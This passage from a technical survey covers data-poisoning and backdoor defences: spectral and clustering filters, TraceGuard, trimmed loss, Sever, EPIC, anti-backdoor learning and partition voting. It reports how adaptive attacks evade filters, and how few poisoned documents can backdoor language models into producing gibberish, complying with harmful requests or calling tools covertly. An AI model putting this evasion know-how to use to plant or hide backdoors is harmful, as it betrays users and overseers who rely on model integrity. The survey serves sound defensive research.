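SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in every case and deleted only 0.2% of the clean images. Activation clustering did much worse than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where poison made up at least 10% of a class. Its average recall was close to a third for three of the attacks, which suggests it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

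SPECTRE did less well in two other studies. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran it on CIFAR-10 with a different network and 1.5% poison. In one test with mislabelled poison, the network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly without a defence, compared with 20.2% after SPECTRE, 19.7% after activation clustering and 31.0% after spectral signatures. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* planted triggers in small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. On one image collection, SPECTRE's detection accuracy never exceeded 50%. Good results with one network and attack may therefore not carry over to another, though neither study isolates the cause.

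Spectral signatures had already failed against another kind of attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the target class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of source and target classes none of these was poisoned, even though the researchers ran it only on the target class. The poisoned images' features were too close to those of the clean images for the filter to separate them.

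### Poison that does not form a group

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only some of the training data to evade activation clustering. Qi and colleagues found a way that also evades the other three filters. Their attack makes the trigger a less reliable predictor of the label during training.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the attacker's label, so the network can learn to predict that label from the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues also added images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels. To fit both kinds of image, the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the image. This should bring the poisoned images' features closer to those of clean images and shrink the gap $\Delta$.

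The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weaker and more varied versions of the trigger in training than at test time. The stronger test-time trigger can then outweigh what the network learned from the correctly labelled images. The variety also scatters the poisoned samples in feature space.

None of the four filters stopped either version of the attack. The version based on Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time without a defence and 62% to 78% of the time after cleaning. The version that used small patches succeeded 97.5% of the time without a defence and at least 93% of the time after cleaning. Spectral signatures found the most poison, but only 13% of it in the Blend version and 10% in the patch version. SPECTRE found 7% in the Blend version and none in the patch version.

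Both changes to the attack were necessary. When Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67% of the poison and cut the attack's success rate to 9%. When they used the same trigger in training and testing, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time, even without a defence. Using fewer poisons was not enough to evade SPECTRE, which still found 84% of the poison when an ordinary Blend attack used only 50 poisoned images.

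This concealment weakens the attack. With 450 correctly labelled trigger images instead of 150, SPECTRE found no poison, but the attack's undefended success rate fell to 56.5%. The attack also became much easier to detect as the number of poisons approached 1,000, because the network then learned the trigger strongly anyway. A linear classifier trained on labels showing which images were poisoned could still partly separate them from the clean ones, but a defender doesn't have those labels. Qi and colleagues tested only filters that rely on separation in feature space, not defenses such as anti-backdoor learning, which relies on how the training loss behaves.

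### TraceGuard: looking for shared influence

A poisoned image and its caption can look plausible together, but a small set of poisons must push the model towards the same target to have any effect. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this shared target, which are harder for an attacker to hide. The poisons may share a phrase, or may link one kind of image to captions that usually describe another.

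TraceGuard filters image-text data before any training on it. It uses CLIP, a ready-made pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors, to compute six measurements for each sample. One of them, called neighbour support, finds the $k$ images most similar to image $i$ and compares their captions with its own:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)} t_i^\top t_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the text vector of the caption, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring images, and $k$ is 10. A low value means that similar images have quite different captions. A second measurement compares the images of samples with similar captions. Two more measure other mismatches between a sample's image neighbours and its text neighbours. The last two record how common the sample's most frequent phrase is in the dataset, and how much deleting one phrase would bring the caption closer to those of similar images.

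Because different attacks show up in different measurements, TraceGuard combines the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place a sample in the most suspicious 10%. It then sets a cutoff so that the samples above it have much higher counts than the rest. Finally, it checks whether the suspects share an uncommon phrase, or whether a small group at the top of a ranking scores far above the rest. Either finding can lead it to replace the first selection. Against an attack called MP-Nav, this last step raised the filter's recall from 5% to 100% and cut the share of clean samples deleted from 20.1% to 4.4%.

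Li and colleagues tested filters against 19 attacks. TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, without needing the poison fraction as an input. The filter with the next highest recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

They then adapted three of the attacks, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could vary the wording of the captions, alter the images so that their neighbours matched better, or both. The table gives selected results, with attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

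| Attack | Adaptation | Filter recall | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, after filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 100% | 26.5% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 13% | 33.9% | 16.5% |
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100% | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100% | 87.3% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
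| MP-Nav | None | 100% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered images | 75% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, new wording didn't hide the poison, and altering the images mostly destroyed the attack. This supports the idea that attacks depend on the patterns TraceGuard measures. The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because two wordings hid most of its poison without weakening the attack. The apparent increase in its success rate from 26.5% to 33.9% may be due to chance, because the rate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across training runs.

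TraceGuard can also fail against attacks not adapted to evade it. In the main test, BadCLIP++ made up 0.3% of the data and TraceGuard found all of it. In other subsets of the data with poison fractions below 5%, it found none, although it deleted 10% of each dataset. Replacing its CLIP networks with a similar pair reduced its recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%. On datasets with no poison, it deleted between 5% and 20% of the samples, because ordinary data contain shared patterns too.

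### When a trigger is just another feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this confusion is unavoidable. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in the ImageNet photo dataset without changing the labels. A network trained on these images was more likely to classify any picture as a cat if someone added a hat to it. The hats were a backdoor, but a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats by chance, and there would be no reason to filter them out.

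Some triggers exist without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole image "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images that included these natural triggers from sets that didn't.

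Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every filter must rely on an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE rely on poison forming a separate group in feature space. The paper supports this conclusion with examples rather than a formal proof, and the argument is most convincing for clean-label backdoors. When labels are wrong, a person can tell a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign from a real speed limit sign, but only by using knowledge that the training set doesn't contain.

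Another approach assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average confidence in the given labels of samples with a certain feature, after training on exactly $k$ other samples with that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the change in confidence from training on one more such sample. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$, because the network gives triggered inputs their correct labels when $k$ is zero and the attacker's label once it has trained on all the poisoned samples.

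Khaddaj and colleagues proved that a defender can identify every sample with the trigger under two conditions. The trigger must be stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that the same number of samples share. The defender must also be able to accurately predict the network's outputs by adding up a separate effect for each training sample. The samples with the trigger are then the group of that size whose members most help the network fit one another's labels. Finding this group exactly is impractical for large datasets and requires knowing its size, so the researchers used an approximate search over several sizes.

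In eight tests on CIFAR-10, deleting the samples that this search selected most often raised accuracy on triggered images from as little as 11% to at least 83%. Clean accuracy fell from 86–87% to 83–85%. Estimating the effects required training 100,000 networks for each test, most of them on random halves of the data. In one test with 5% poison, even half of the data contained so much poison that one more poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. Near-copies of a sample lower one another's influence estimates in the same way.

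An attacker could also choose a trigger weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a filter to flag the weaker one instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever an attacker could most easily use to manipulate the model. A defender who wants to undo tampering might still prefer to delete the planted trigger and keep the natural feature, which may help the model classify ordinary images.

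### Filtering and robust learning as one problem

Manoj and Blum, by contrast, assumed a lot about the attack. Their framework has two classes, and some classifier of the kind being trained labels all clean data correctly. The attacker adds triggered samples with false labels. A trigger never changes an input's true label, and for the results on filtering, the defender knows every trigger the attacker might use.

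Whether a backdoor is possible depends on memorisation capacity, the number of separate regions outside the clean data where the classifier could give any answer without changing its answers on clean data. A backdoor attack provably exists if a trigger can reach at least one such region, and no attack of this kind can succeed otherwise. For linear classifiers on data that use $s$ of $d$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$ when triggers can shift an input in any direction. If the clean data fill a solid convex region that contains all possible inputs, the capacity of a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin is zero.

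Two further theorems connect filtering with learning a robust classifier, which is one that rarely makes a mistake on new inputs even when the attacker may add any trigger from the known set. Both require enough clean samples and a set of possible classifiers and triggers simple enough to learn from a finite sample.

The first theorem applies when at most a third of the training set is poison. Suppose a filter keeps nearly all the clean samples, and some classifier correctly labels nearly all the samples left after filtering, under every possible trigger. The defender can then learn a robust classifier by searching for one that meets this condition.

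The second theorem is the converse, and applies when at most a sixth of the training set is poison. If a learning method produces a robust classifier even when the share of poison is twice what it is in that set, the defender can use the method to build a filter whose output is clean enough for robust training. Roughly, the trigger doesn't change a robust classifier's predictions, so those predictions will differ from the false labels on the poisons, and the defender can use the mismatch to identify them.

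A method that learns to resist backdoors without deleting any data can therefore also be used to filter them out, at least under these conditions. The filter can miss some poisoned samples, because the theorems require only that robust training on the remaining data succeeds. The theorems don't establish how much computation this takes. Filtering out backdoors and learning to resist them are equally hard computationally only if the defender can efficiently find the classifier with the fewest errors under all possible triggers, which is often impractical.

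Under the same assumptions, a defender can detect an attack that measuring clean accuracy would miss. If no classifier can correctly classify nearly all the training samples under every possible trigger, the training set must contain poison. Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST by training networks to withstand small changes to the images, and the training loss rose with the share of poison. A defender could still miss a trigger outside the set they considered.

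## Removing or down-weighting suspects during training

A filter that scores each sample once can't correct its mistakes, including those made because poison had already distorted the scoring model. A defender who cleans during training can rescore the samples as the model improves. Training already computes each sample's loss and gradient, which show how the sample moves the decision boundary. Deleting some of the poison should move the boundary partway back, which may expose poisoned samples that the model had fitted. But if the first deletions remove clean samples, the boundary can move towards the poison, and the next round may delete more clean samples.

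### Keeping the samples that fit best

The loss filter for linear classifiers deletes the samples with the highest loss once. Trimmed loss repeats the step. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used it to defend linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. For a training set with $n$ honest samples and $p$ poisons, their algorithm, TRIM, works as follows:

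1. Fit a model to $n$ samples chosen at random.
2. Compute the loss of every sample under this model, including the samples left out.
3. Keep the $n$ samples with the lowest loss.
4. Fit a new model to these samples and return to step 2, until the loss stops falling.

A sample deleted in one round can return in the next. TRIM assumes that harmful poison has a high loss under any model that fits the honest data well.

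Ideally, the algorithm would find the model and the set of $n$ samples that together give the lowest possible loss. Let $L^*$ be the average loss of a model trained only on the honest samples, and let $\alpha=p/n$. The honest samples are one possible choice of set, so the best choice has a total loss of at most $nL^*$. It contains at most $p$ poisons and therefore at least $(1-\alpha)n$ honest samples, whose average loss is at most

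$$\frac{L^*}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, this bound is 25% above $L^*$. But it does not cover the other $\alpha n$ clean samples, and TRIM may stop at a suboptimal set.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training data. Their strongest attack multiplied the squared error of an undefended model by up to 156. With TRIM, the error was within 1% of its value without poison.

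TRIM was given the number of poisoned points, which a real defender wouldn't know. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) proposed trying several guesses and choosing the first one after which further deletions barely reduce the training loss. In the paper's test on the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and this method brought it back to 8.51. The method relies on the poison having a much higher loss than the honest data.

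Shen and Sanghavi extended trimmed loss to deep networks in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018). A large network can eventually fit almost any label, so a low loss at the end of training is little evidence that a sample is clean. But they observed that networks fitted clean samples earlier than bad ones, so they stopped the first rounds of training early and kept the samples with the lowest loss. They also restarted from random weights each round to make the network less likely to get stuck. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Systematic" means that all the wrong labels in a class are the same.

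| Wrong labels | No defence | Trimmed loss | Trained on the clean samples only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, systematic | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |

Shen and Sanghavi used the true share of clean data to set how many samples to keep. They also tested trimmed loss against four backdoors, with poison equal to 5% of the target class. It cut the attack success rate from at least 96% to at most 1.3%, but did poorly without early stopping.

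### Two starting points, two boundaries

The result of trimming can depend on where it starts. In a variant of the earlier one-dimensional data, the honest samples are 95 negatives at −1.8, five negatives at −5.8, 96 positives at +2 and four positives at +1. The attacker adds six poisons at +1 with negative labels. The defender trains an SVM with $C=1$ and keeps the 200 samples with the lowest hinge loss.

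Suppose the defender starts with the score $f(x)=x$, whose boundary is at 0. Every clean sample has zero loss and each poisoned sample has a loss of 2, so trimming removes exactly the six poisoned samples. Retraining puts the boundary at −0.4, midway between the nearest clean samples of the two classes, and further rounds don't move it.

If the defender starts by training on all 206 samples, the six negative labels at +1 outweigh the four positive ones, and the SVM learns the score $2x-3$, which puts the boundary at +1.5. The poisoned samples have zero loss, while the four clean positives at +1 each have a loss of 2. Trimming deletes those four, plus two samples chosen arbitrarily from the 202 with zero loss. Retraining leaves the boundary at +1.5, and the next round deletes the same four positives.

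The boundary at −0.4 is better than the one at +1.5 even by the defender's own training objective, which is about 0.26 for the first and 2 for the second, including the SVM's penalty on $w$. But the algorithm cannot get from the second to the first. TRIM's random start would rarely help, because almost every random set of 200 samples contains more poisons than honest positives at +1.

Shen and Sanghavi's theory has a similar condition on the starting point. They proved that when the data mix several linear relationships, trimming converges to one of them if that relationship's share of the data exceeds the fraction kept and the starting model is close enough to it relative to the others.

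An attacker can exploit this weakness by outnumbering the honest samples in one small group. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, demonstrated this on artificial data by adding 30 poisons to one of three groups of 20 points. TRIM deleted the group's honest points and made the damage worse. On photographs of faces, at the highest level of poisoning, TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy in one group but increased the loss in another from 24 to 26 points.

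The same paper proves that a learner cannot reliably resist such an attack if it decides each group's label from that group's samples alone. The proof doesn't cover defences that involve people, who could check the labels in a vulnerable group. Poison with a low loss, like the poison Koh and colleagues designed, can also survive trimming without outnumbering any group.

### Sever: gradients that point the same way

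Loss shows how badly a sample fits, but not which way it pulls the model. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, used the direction of the pull as well. Their algorithm applies the spectral signatures score to gradients instead of features:

1. Train a model on the current samples.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample's loss.
3. Score each gradient by its squared distance from the average gradient, measured along the direction in which the gradients vary most.
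4. Delete the samples with the highest scores and return to step 1.

Sever assumes that the gradients of clean samples have variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A small group of poisons can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point roughly the same way, and such gradients create unusually high variance in that direction.

The limit on variance also limits the harm from any poison that remains. Let $q$ be the share of poison and $\Delta$ the gap between the average poisoned and clean gradients. As with features, the gap adds at least $q(1-q)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance in its direction. It also shifts the overall average gradient by $q\lVert\Delta\rVert$. If filtering has reduced the variance in every direction to at most $K\sigma^2$, for some constant $K$, then

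$$q\lVert\Delta\rVert\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Kq}{1-q}}$$

With 1% poison, the shift is at most about $0.1\sigma\sqrt K$ regardless of the number of features, whereas the sphere filter allows larger shifts as that number grows. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a guarantee for Sever that also depends on the square root of the poison fraction and not on the number of features.

One test of Sever used an SVM trained on the Enron spam data and attacks from Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, test error never exceeded 7.34% under Sever, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% under the other defences, which included distance and loss filters. The error without poison was 3%.

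With 3% poison, the error reached 13.53%. Six of the 48 attacks did much more damage than the rest because the first model classified some of their poisons correctly. Those poisons had zero loss and zero gradient, so Sever could not detect them. Deleting other poisons moved the boundary back, and the model then misclassified the hidden ones. The experiment allowed only two rounds of deletion. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

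As with TRIM, the researchers used the true poison fraction to decide how many samples Sever should delete. Sever did only moderately well against the subpopulation attacks on faces. In the two groups where TRIM left accuracy losses of −2 and 26 points, Sever left losses of 17 and 18. Once the model has fitted the poisons in a group, the clean samples in that group may have larger gradients than the poisons. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions, which weakens Sever's main assumption.

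### EPIC: gradients that stand alone

Sever looks for poisons whose gradients point in a similar direction, but the poisons in a targeted attack on a deep network may have quite different gradients. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched for the smallest set of poisons that could make such an attack work. About 8% of the 500 poisons were necessary for gradient matching against a network trained from scratch, compared with about 90% of the poisons for bullseye polytope against a network in which only the last layer was trained.

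The effective poisons start as different images, so during training their gradients take different paths towards the gradient of the mislabelled target. Early on, they become isolated from their own class and from one another. They don't necessarily have the highest loss. When Yang and colleagues deleted the samples with the highest loss, they removed many clean images and kept much of the effective poison.

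Their defence, EPIC, deletes the isolated samples instead:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period, such as ten passes.
2. In each class, choose 10% to 30% of the samples as medoids, which are representatives chosen so that every sample's gradient is close to that of some medoid.
3. Assign each sample to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Delete every medoid to which no other sample belongs.
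5. Train for a few more passes and return to step 2.

To save time, EPIC compares gradients only at the input to the last layer. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with up to 1% poison.

| Attack | Layers trained | Attack success, no defence → EPIC | Test accuracy, no defence → EPIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent (a clean-label backdoor) | All, from scratch | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
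| Bullseye polytope | Last only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |

If only a few poisons matter, a filter can stop an attack despite low recall. This may be why, in Han and colleagues' comparison, EPIC defeated most gradient-matching attacks even though it found only 60 of 500 poisons.

An adaptive attacker could make the poisons' gradients similar. Two poisons with nearly identical gradients could belong to the same medoid, and EPIC would then keep both. Yang and colleagues argue that controlling gradients throughout training would require too much computation and might weaken the attack. They also suggest that an attacker might choose base images that produce clustered gradients, but they tested neither approach.

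Training can also limit every sample's influence without deciding which ones are poisoned. DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, caps the length of each sample's gradient and adds random noise. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but test accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found DP-SGD relatively ineffective against a strong indiscriminate attack.

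### Anti-backdoor learning: samples learned too fast

Trimmed loss treats samples that a network learns slowly as suspicious. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, instead suspected the samples it learns quickly. They put nine different backdoors into CIFAR-10, and each time the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than what a cat looks like. For six of the nine backdoors, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

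This seems to contradict Shen and Sanghavi, who found that a network learned backdoor poisons more slowly than clean images. The most likely explanation is the amount of poison, which was 250 images in their experiment and 10% of the dataset in the later one. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell faster at higher poison fractions. A defender who trims the samples with the highest loss would keep poison that the network had learned quickly.

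Anti-backdoor learning uses the fast-learned samples to remove the backdoor:

1. Train on all the data, but whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, reverse the training step for that sample to push its loss back up. Poisons tend to fall below the threshold anyway, because the network learns them so fast.
2. When the average loss levels off, set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as suspects.
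3. Continue training on the other 99%, while increasing the loss on the suspects.

The third step is needed because the network has already learned the backdoor by the time its poisons are identifiable. The loss for this step is

$$\mathcal L=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{rest}}(\ell)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{suspects}}(\ell)$$

The suspects therefore have negative weight. Since the formula averages over each set separately, one suspect counts as much as 99 other samples. Suppose half the dataset is poisoned, including all the suspects. The other poisoned samples have a total weight of 49/99, or about 0.5, against −1 for the suspects, so training can still break the link between the trigger and the label. Li and colleagues found that setting aside 1% was enough even with half the dataset poisoned. Across ten attacks, their networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on clean data,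 and the backdoors succeeded about as often as random guessing would.

The defence's main assumption is that networks learn backdoors quickly. Two of the nine attacks, which manipulated the network's features, slowed the fall in loss somewhat. Li and colleagues argue that a hard-to-learn trigger will be weak or need more poisoned data. One version of Qi and colleagues' attack casts some doubt on this, because it remained highly effective even though its trigger was a less reliable clue during training.

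Small attacks are also a problem. Some backdoors work with 50 or 100 poisoned images, so if the suspects are 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, most of them would be clean. If the dataset contained no poison, the third step would train the network to misclassify 500 correctly labelled images.

### Outvoting the poison

A defender can avoid having to identify the poison by limiting how much any one sample can affect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, did this by splitting the training data among many models:

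1. Use a hash of each sample's content to assign it to one of $k$ partitions.
2. Train a separate model on each partition, with a method that always produces the same model from the same data.
3. Let all $k$ models classify each new input, and return the class with the most votes.

Adding a poisoned sample changes only one partition, because every other sample keeps the same hash. It therefore changes at most one model and one vote, as does deleting a sample. Altering a sample amounts to deleting one and inserting another, so it can change two votes.

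Suppose class $a$ wins with $N_a$ votes and another class $c$ has $N_c$. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from $a$ to $c$, which narrows the gap by two. After $r$ such changes, $a$ has $N_a-r$ votes and $c$ has $N_c+r$. If ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, the prediction provably stays the same for up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_a-\max_{c\ne a}\bigl(N_c+\mathbf 1[c<a]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

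insertions or deletions. Here $\mathbf 1[c<a]$ is 1 if $c$ would win a tie against $a$ and 0 otherwise. For example, if 33 of 50 models vote for "ship" and 12 for "airplane", ten poisons can reduce the lead only to 23 against 22.

This certificate holds whatever the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

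Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted poisons on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the EPIC tests used up to 500 poisons. The certificate covers the worst possible attack, so their voting defense may work against many more poisons in practice.

This method lowers accuracy on clean inputs because each model trains on so little data. For an image's prediction to withstand more than 500 insertions, the winning class needs a lead of at least 1,002 votes, which requires at least that many models. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each model can have only about 60 on average. Adding more models raises the largest possible lead, but each model then trains on fewer images and is more likely to vote for the wrong class.

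If the attacker can change only labels, the loss of accuracy should be smaller. Levine and Feizi's second version lets every model learn from all the images without their labels and splits only the labels among the partitions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a later method that strengthens the certificates by using each sample to train several models.

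Much better certificates may require models that learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction requires $m$ clean samples, no defence using a training set of $N$ samples can withstand more than on the order of $N/m$ poisons. Deep Partition Aggregation can train $N/m$ models on $m$ samples each, and if nearly all of them agree, changing the result takes about $N/(2m)$ poisons. If the conjecture is true, this method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as little data as possible.

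## How much poison can remain, and what over-cleaning costs

Deep Partition Aggregation guarantees that a prediction can withstand a certain number of poisoned examples. Evaluations of filters usually report recall instead, which is the share of poisoned examples the filter catches. Whether 99% recall is enough depends on how much harm the missed 1% can do.

### What a few survivors can do

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested a poisoning attack on a network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "left" and "stop". The attacker added a faint clap to 5,407 of about 85,500 training recordings, all from a class of miscellaneous words, and relabelled them "left". Without a defence, the network classified 99.75% of miscellaneous test words containing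 the clap as "left".

The researchers then simulated filters that left a fixed number of poisons in the training set. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, while overall accuracy stayed at around 95%. A filter with 99% recall would leave 54 poisons, and over ten trials with that many, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

They also tested a real filter, which clusters the recordings by sound and deletes those whose label is in the minority in their cluster. The table shows its results for different triggers. Each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time without a defence.

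| Trigger | Filter recall | Poisons left (approx.) | Attack success after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistle | 99.82% | 10 | 1.2% |
| Faint clap | 99.72% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Music | 98.61% | 75 | 20.8% |
| Dog's bark | 97.56% | 132 | 22.1% |
| Loud clap | 0.02% | 5,406 | 99.5% |

Recall for whistles and music differs by just over one percentage point, but seven or eight times as many music poisons survived. Some of the difference in attack success may come from the triggers themselves. The filter missed almost all the loud-clap poisons, probably because those recordings sounded so alike that they formed their own clusters, where "left" was the majority label.

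### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger training datasets did not dilute the effect of samples that plant backdoors in language models. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

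The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents and failed on every size with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

This makes high recall less reassuring. If an attacker plants 25,000 such documents and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain. Reducing that to 100 would take a recall of 99.6%. At the average length in the study, 25,000 documents would still be only about 0.016% of the largest training set. A filter with recall $r$ multiplies the number of documents an attacker needs by $1/(1-r)$, or 100 for a recall of 99%, assuming the surviving documents are as effective as the average one. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters.

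They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisons needed. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$\text{attack success}\;\approx\;0.86\,n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

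Here $n$ is the number of training samples and $m$ the number of poisons. With 10,000 samples, the curve gives a success rate of 1% for 5 poisons, 11% for 10, 55% for 20 and 78% for 30. A filter that cuts 200 poisons to 20 would still let the attack succeed more than half the time, while one that cuts them to 10 would stop most attempts. The number of poisons needed for 50% success rises only from about 17 to 20 as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same data.

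The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies a lot between settings. In one experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages after a trigger, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs to study backdoors that make an AI agent call a tool covertly. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied an add-on to a small language model and found a measurable effect with 15 poisoned examples and near-certain success with 50. A defender therefore can't treat any one number as a safe limit.

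The evidence on whether such backdoors last is also incomplete. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters and did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. In smaller experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in one fine-tuning test it almost eliminated them.

### When the fraction matters

Clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor partly because it doesn't contain the trigger. In the earlier linear examples, the trigger's feature was zero in every clean input, so no amount of clean data pulled on that feature's weight. An indiscriminate attack, by contrast, has to move the boundary where clean data lie, so every clean sample counteracts it. Six poisons at +20 moved the midpoint boundary by 0.62 when the negative class had 100 clean points, but would move it by only 0.07 if the class had 1,000.

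Experiments on indiscriminate attacks often change the number and the fraction of poisoned examples together. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with 750, 1,000 and 1,250 images, and test accuracy fell to 82%, 77% and 70%. The dataset stayed the same size, so these results cannot show whether the number or the fraction mattered. Some attacks on language models also depend on the fraction, including Phantom Transfer, covered in the next section.

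Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage to language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to $\epsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number.

This is surprising because a simple argument gives $a=2$. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. If $a$ were 2, deleting 99% of the poison would cut the damage by a factor of 10,000.

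To explain other exponents, they analysed a linear regression on data in which rare, extreme samples carry useful information. Training limits each sample's contribution to a cutoff $\tau$. A higher cutoff keeps more of the rare information, so the error it causes shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$, but it also lets the poison shift the result by an amount that grows like $\epsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the data and the attack. The total is smallest when the two effects are of similar size, which gives

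$$\tau\;\propto\;\epsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)},\qquad \text{damage}\;\propto\;\epsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

The exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. Let $q$ describe how quickly extreme samples become rare, so that the chance of a value above $t$ is $t^{-q}$. If samples vastly outnumber parameters, the exponent is $2-2/q$. If the ratio of parameters to samples stays fixed while the poison becomes rarer, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$. With $q=4$, deleting 99% of the poison reduces the damage 1,000-fold in the first case but only about 22-fold in the second.

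The difference arises because each sample in this model affects only one parameter. With plenty of data, every parameter receives many clean and poisoned samples, and the outcome depends on their ratio. With less data, most parameters receive no poison, but those that do have only a few clean samples to outweigh it, and clean samples that affect other parameters don't help.

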